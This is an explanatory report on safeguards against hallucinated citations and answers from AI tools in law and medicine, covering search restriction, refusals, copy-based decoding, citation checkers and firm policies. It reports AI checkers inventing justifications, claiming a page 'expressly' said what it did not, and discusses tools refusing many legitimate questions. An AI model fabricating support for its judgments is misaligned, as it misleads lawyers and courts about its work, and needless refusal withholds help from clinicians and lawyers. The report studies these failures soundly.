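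Europe offers a rougher test of stricter rules. Researchers could ask clinicians in the EU and Britain what they have used since OpenEvidence's withdrawal in April 2026, and compare those tools' errors with OpenEvidence's on the same questions. If most clinicians went back to guidelines and colleagues, they may mainly have lost time. If they switched to less accurate chatbots, rules meant to protect patients may have exposed patients to more errors. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

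## Which safeguards have evidence behind them

No one seems to have measured how any safeguard affects the number of errors that reach courts or patients. The best evidence comes from tests with prepared questions or planted errors, and several of the measures that courts and law firms rely on most have no published figures.

| Evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors in real filings or patient care | None known |
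| Better results on test questions or planted errors | Restricting the search, filtering passages and rewriting queries, copying from sources, having a model check citations |
| Seen in use, but nobody has isolated the effect | Refusing to answer, a second reader, firm policies, training |
| Asserted only | Commercial citation checkers, required hyperlinks, disclosure certificates |

### Restricting the search to trusted sources

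The clearest test of limiting which sites a tool may search is Masanneck (2025), *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*. On March 18, 2025, researchers in Düsseldorf asked three versions of Perplexity, a general-purpose search assistant, 130 neurology questions. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only two sites that carry the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines and journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which setting had produced them.

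| Perplexity version | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which the team tested between March 11 and 15, got 82% right. A free setting in a consumer product therefore matched a specialist tool on these questions.

The restriction had less effect on the worst answers. The graders marked an answer "wrong" if it was incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful, and "inaccurate" if it had smaller faults. Sonar's share of wrong answers fell by about a third, from 12%. That share hardly changed in the two stronger versions, so most of their gain came from inaccurate answers becoming correct.

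The design also favored the restriction, because the researchers had written the questions from the Academy's guidelines, and limiting Perplexity to the Academy's sites directed it to the answers. Masanneck acknowledges this and suggests repeating the test with European guidelines as the only permitted source. A physician with an unfamiliar question often won't know which site holds the answer, and a short list of sites can exclude a new trial or sources on a problem that falls between specialties. The team proposes a program that would choose the sites for each question, but has not tested one.

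The main legal research tools already search only their publishers' own collections, and the 2024 versions still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the Stanford questions.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for the poor search results they had documented in medicine. The first filters out irrelevant passages before the model sees them. This could be expected to help, because Llama's answers were over 8% less factual when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. But a filter cannot add missing passages, and the 16 retrieved for each question together covered only a third of the essential points in the model answers. The second remedy therefore addresses the search itself, by rewriting the user's question into a better query.

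The researchers tested the remedies on five sets of medical questions. Together, the remedies raised Llama's score by 12% on MedMCQA and 8.2% on MedXpertQA, two of the harder sets. GPT-4o's scores on those sets rose by 3.4% and 6.6%. Scores on exam questions don't show whether the citations improved or harmful answers became rarer.

Both steps add processing time to every question, and a filter can discard the passage that matters. In the medical system that searched images of pages, a filter discarded a relevant page in 20% of the errors.

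### Refusing when the sources are thin

A tool can also decline to answer when its search finds too little. This prevents false answers but can also withhold many useful ones. Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of the questions in the Stanford study without a complete answer, and UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the questions in the NYU study.

Refusals make the remaining answers more reliable only if the tool is more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a tool would answer 20 of 100 questions wrongly. If it declines 30 at random, about 14 of the other 70 answers will be wrong, which is still 20%. If the 30 it declines include 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, only 5 of the 70 answers will be wrong, or about 7%.

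Ask Practical Law AI does not seem to have refused the right questions, since 46% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A vendor could test this by making its tool answer the questions it had refused and grading the results, but none seems to have published such a test. The harm from refusals also depends on what users do next. A physician who gets no answer may open a guideline or ask a chatbot that rarely refuses.

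### Copying the source's own words

Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, describe a way to keep a model closer to its sources while it writes. A language model normally picks each word from a list of candidates with probabilities attached. CoCoLex computes a second list from the retrieved text by finding places where the model's internal state was similar and noting which word came next there. It then mixes the two:

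probability of a word = λ × (model's probability) + (1 − λ) × (copying probability)

The weight λ on the model's own prediction is *e*^(−*H*), where *H* measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. With no uncertainty, λ is 1 and the prediction is used unchanged. As uncertainty rises to its maximum, λ falls to about 0.37 and copying gets the remaining 63% of the weight.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of legal questions with two small models. On American court opinions, it raised Mistral-7B's score for faithfulness to the retrieved text from 74.0 to 79.5 out of 100, and its score for agreement with a reference answer from 42.4 to 58.1. Software calculated both scores. A legal expert also rated answers to 25 questions on European human rights law, and the average faithfulness rating rose from 4.24 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. An older method meant to make models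 rely more on their sources lowered the faithfulness score on the American opinions to about 66.

CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation. It also needs access to the model's internal states, which a company that rents GPT or Claude usually does not have.

Santosh and colleagues gave the system documents already known to be relevant, so their results don't include failures to find the right document. A model that is confident in a misreading will mostly keep its own wording rather than copy from the source. Copying can also reproduce the wrong passage from a relevant opinion. In *Chizmar*, Westlaw's tool mistook the trial court's ruling for the Alaska Supreme Court's, and quoting that ruling word for word would not have corrected the error.

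### Checking that a cited case exists

Software can check a finished document whichever tool wrote it. The easiest check is whether each cited case exists, which requires only a search in a database of opinions. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and asked AI agents to find them. In the researchers' own agent software, every model except the smallest found more than 80% of the invented cases and more than 80% of the citations that paired one case's name with another's number.

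False alarms were the larger problem, because the agents used a free database, CourtListener, that does not hold every opinion. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, partly because it searched other sources before flagging a citation. A checker built on Westlaw or Lexis should raise fewer false alarms, but people representing themselves, who account for most of the recorded American cases, seldom have access to one.

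Even a reputable source can contain a nonexistent case. Charlotin lists *Gharavi v. Google*, in which a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a legal research and news service, and declined to impose sanctions.

### Checking quotations and claims

Software can check a quotation by searching the cited opinion for the quoted words, but checking whether a source supports a claim requires understanding both the claim and the source. In the Princeton test, the GPT-5 agent found 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers. Wrong page numbers were hard to catch partly because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers.

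Among the best agents, GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were right. Half the excerpts in the test contained an error. Errors would be much rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of flags would be false.

Apurv Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* tests more closely whether models can tell if a source supports a claim. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations received the text of the substituted source and judged whether it supported the statement. They caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

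The models tended to accept a page because it was about the right subject. In one example, the statement quoted a case about misleading investors as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". The substituted page was about competition among Atlantic City casinos, but GPT-5 accepted it and supported its decision with a sentence that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the explanations for such misses, the model claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something it did not. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation could become more confident in a bad citation.

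Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and not to settle for a related topic. The table applies his results for court opinions to an imaginary document with 95 correct citations and 5 that point to the wrong page.

| Model and prompt | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Errors found, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
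| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 36.5% | 4.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 51.5% | 5.1% | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, ordinary | 59.8% | 13.1% | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict | 73.2% | 19.5% | 4 | 19 |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective. That holds for most of them, but with the strict prompt Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more errors and raised only one point more false alarms. Three legal analysts also disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels in a small sample, so some pages planted as errors may have supported the statement.

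An ordinary text search is often a better tool than a language model for checking a quotation. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a statement containing a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught almost all of these mismatches with very little computation. Checking claims takes much more. The GPT-5 agent in the Princeton test used all 30 of its allowed steps on 30% of the short excerpts it checked, and the longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations.

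### Commercial checkers and the missing accuracy figures

No accuracy figures seem to be public for the best-known commercial checkers, or for any checker that a court uses. Clearbrief, a prominent add-in for Microsoft Word, flags missing sources, formatting errors and statements whose meaning seems far from that of the cited source, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). It does not use generative AI, so the company argues that it cannot add hallucinations of its own. It can still give a bad citation a good score. A sentence that states the opposite of what a court decided shares most of its vocabulary with the opinion, and a similarity score may not reflect the difference.

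Schafer (2026), the founder of Clearbrief, writes in *How the largest global firms are operationalizing responsible AI with citation-checking policies* that courts are among the company's customers. She also offers firms a template policy that says lawyers must run the software on every citation and keep a record. The record would prove that someone ran the check, but not that the check was accurate or that anyone acted on the flags.

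Charlotin sells a checker called PelAIkan alongside his database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not determined whether a brief contained hallucinations, but he reports that PelAIkan found at least two, as well as several misrepresentations. Such finds show that the software can be useful, but measuring its accuracy would also require counting the errors it missed and the genuine citations it flagged. The Princeton agent similarly found more than ten citation errors that people had made in briefs filed before 2022.

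Buyers could get figures by testing products themselves. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* presents the Princeton test as a benchmark for citation checking, and its excerpts are public. A court could run the excerpts through a product before buying it, though a vendor could also tune its product to them. The court would have a better test if it planted new errors in old briefs from its own files.

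A proposal described by the National Law Review would require lawyers to link every cited case, statute and regulation to a reputable database. Nobody can link to a case that does not exist, so the rule should expose invented cases before filing, and it would save judges time. So far, these benefits have been claimed but not demonstrated. The rule would not directly stop lawyers from citing a real case for a point it does not support, although judges could open the case more quickly.

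### Second readers, policies and training

Law firms relied on a second reader long before AI. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a federal court in California wrote that a supervising lawyer should "at minimum" read every pleading and check its citations. If each of two readers catches 80% of errors and they work independently, 4% will get past both. The benefit disappears if each assumes that the other has done the checking. All five lawyers who signed the Lexos filings broke the rule on reasonable inquiry, so a filing signed by several lawyers may not have been checked by several lawyers.

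Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, had AI training, an AI policy and a separate citation review, but still filed court papers with errors. In April 2026, partner Andrew Dietderich told a bankruptcy judge by letter that one of the firm's motions contained AI hallucinations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers, including wrong page numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases.

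The firm's manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion, according to Legal Business' *S&C apologises following discovery of AI hallucinations in Chapter 15 motion*. Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the errors. Some of the errors appeared to be human, and the review should have caught those too. He did not name the AI program (Insurance Journal, 2026), so the case is evidence about the firm's procedures, not about grounded tools.

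Gordon Rees, a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers, adopted an AI policy in June 2023 and updated it in July 2025. That summer, one of its lawyers filed papers in a hospital's bankruptcy with what the judge called "pervasive inaccurate, misleading, and fabricated citations". *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) reproduces much of the judge's decision. The firm paid $55,721 in other parties' legal fees. In September 2025 it began requiring citation checks for every pleading, including a check that citations "reflect what the cases actually say", and in October it trained its partners using the case as a warning.

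The judge publicly reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps before and after the error came to light. The firm's policies thus helped protect it from sanctions, although they had not prevented the filings. In February 2026, Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* reported that an opponent in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* had accused Gordon Rees of again filing a brief containing AI hallucinations.

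Policies and training were not enough to prevent the errors in these cases, but they may have prevented others. Large firms file thousands of documents, and nobody outside a firm can count the errors that its policy stopped. A firm could estimate the effect by checking random samples of its filings from before and after it adopted a policy. None seems to have published such a comparison.

Training also has to cover what the software does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm who believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. It did not, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. Her belief gave her little reason to check the citations herself. General warnings would not have corrected it, but a five-minute demonstration might have.

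Certificates disclosing AI use take almost no effort, but nobody seems to have measured their effect on errors. They may remind a careless lawyer to check, but they work only if the signer is honest and knows who used AI. The Gordon Rees lawyer told the court in August 2025 that nobody had used generative AI to prepare her motion, but she later admitted knowing that someone had.

Having a person open every source is the most thorough of these procedures and takes the most time. At an assumed ten minutes per citation, checking the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would have taken four and a half hours. The two firms paid $31,100 for not checking them. But many briefs have no errors, and checking those takes just as long without avoiding a sanction.

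### Testing a tool before wide use

An organization can also test a tool on its own questions before giving it to everyone. The New Jersey public defenders did this with NotebookLM, and the problems they found led them to help build a search tool instead. Most policies can't be shown to have changed which tools an office uses.

No hospital seems to have published error rates from testing OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI before adopting it, or from monitoring it afterwards. NYU's comparison came closest, since it used questions from the hospital's own physicians, but it was a research project and did not report how the hospital chose its tools. Hospitals may well run such tests privately.

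A hospital could run a useful test with only 300 dosing questions that its clinicians had asked. Pharmacists would compare each answer with the cited source and the drug's label, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per question. If they found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1%. The hospital would have to repeat at least part of the test when the vendor changed the product, so it would need the vendor to announce changes. It should also record omissions, which a comparison with the cited source will not reveal.

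### The three false quotations in *Farris*

The CoCounsel draft in *Farris* attributed invented words to three real authorities, so it makes a good test of what each safeguard can catch. The Sixth Circuit printed all three quotations:

- **Sentencing Guidelines commentary:** "[m]ere presence or knowledge of the offense is not sufficient" to make someone a participant
- ***Washington*:** "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient"
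- ***Anthony*:** "[t]here was no evidence [the defendant] directed or supervised anyone else"

The judges looked for similar wording in other authorities and found none, so the quotations were not real ones attributed to the wrong source. The table shows the likely result of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Commentary | *Washington* | *Anthony* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search restricted to trusted sources | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
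| Check that the authority exists | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Required hyperlink | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Text search for the quotation | Caught if the database includes it | Caught | Caught |
| Model compares the claim with the source | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Disclosure certificate or AI policy | Only if it led someone to check | Only if it led someone to check | Only if it led someone to check |
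| Second person opens the source | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The table omits filtering, refusal and copying from sources because the judges did not establish whether the drafting function had searched for anything. If the model never received the text of *Washington*, it had no passage to filter or copy. A rule against quoting any document the system had not retrieved would have stopped all three quotations in that case.

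Text search takes the least effort of the checks that work. Lawyers use square brackets to mark changes to a quotation, so a search for the exact characters in "[t]here was no evidence [the defendant] directed" would fail even if the quotation were genuine. The software should instead search for the unaltered pieces, such as "directed or supervised anyone else". It also needs the right documents. Many citation checkers cover only court opinions, so they can't check quotations from the Guidelines commentary.

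A model comparing claims with sources might have missed the brief's false account of *Washington*. The brief cited page 985, but the court's decision to uphold the longer sentence is on pages 983 and 984. A checker that reads only the cited page, as in Verma's test, could find a discussion of the same subject there and accept the false account. The error about *Anthony* is even harder to catch, because the court did remove an increase in that case, but for a different reason.

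A citation checker from the same company was probably available when the lawyer filed his main brief on October 21, 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1572*). Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025) notes that, the month before, Westlaw had launched a feature that flags case citations it cannot verify. If the feature checked only whether the cases existed, it would have passed both *Washington* and *Anthony*.

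A human procedure exposed the full extent of the problem. The judges ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any differences from his briefs. If he had done the same before filing, he would have found that all three quotations were missing from the authorities, and he probably would have noticed that *Washington* was decided the other way.

Text search would also have failed if the draft had made the same claims without quotation marks, because there would have been no quotation to look up. Someone has to read the case to check such claims. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware on November 13, 2026, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief.
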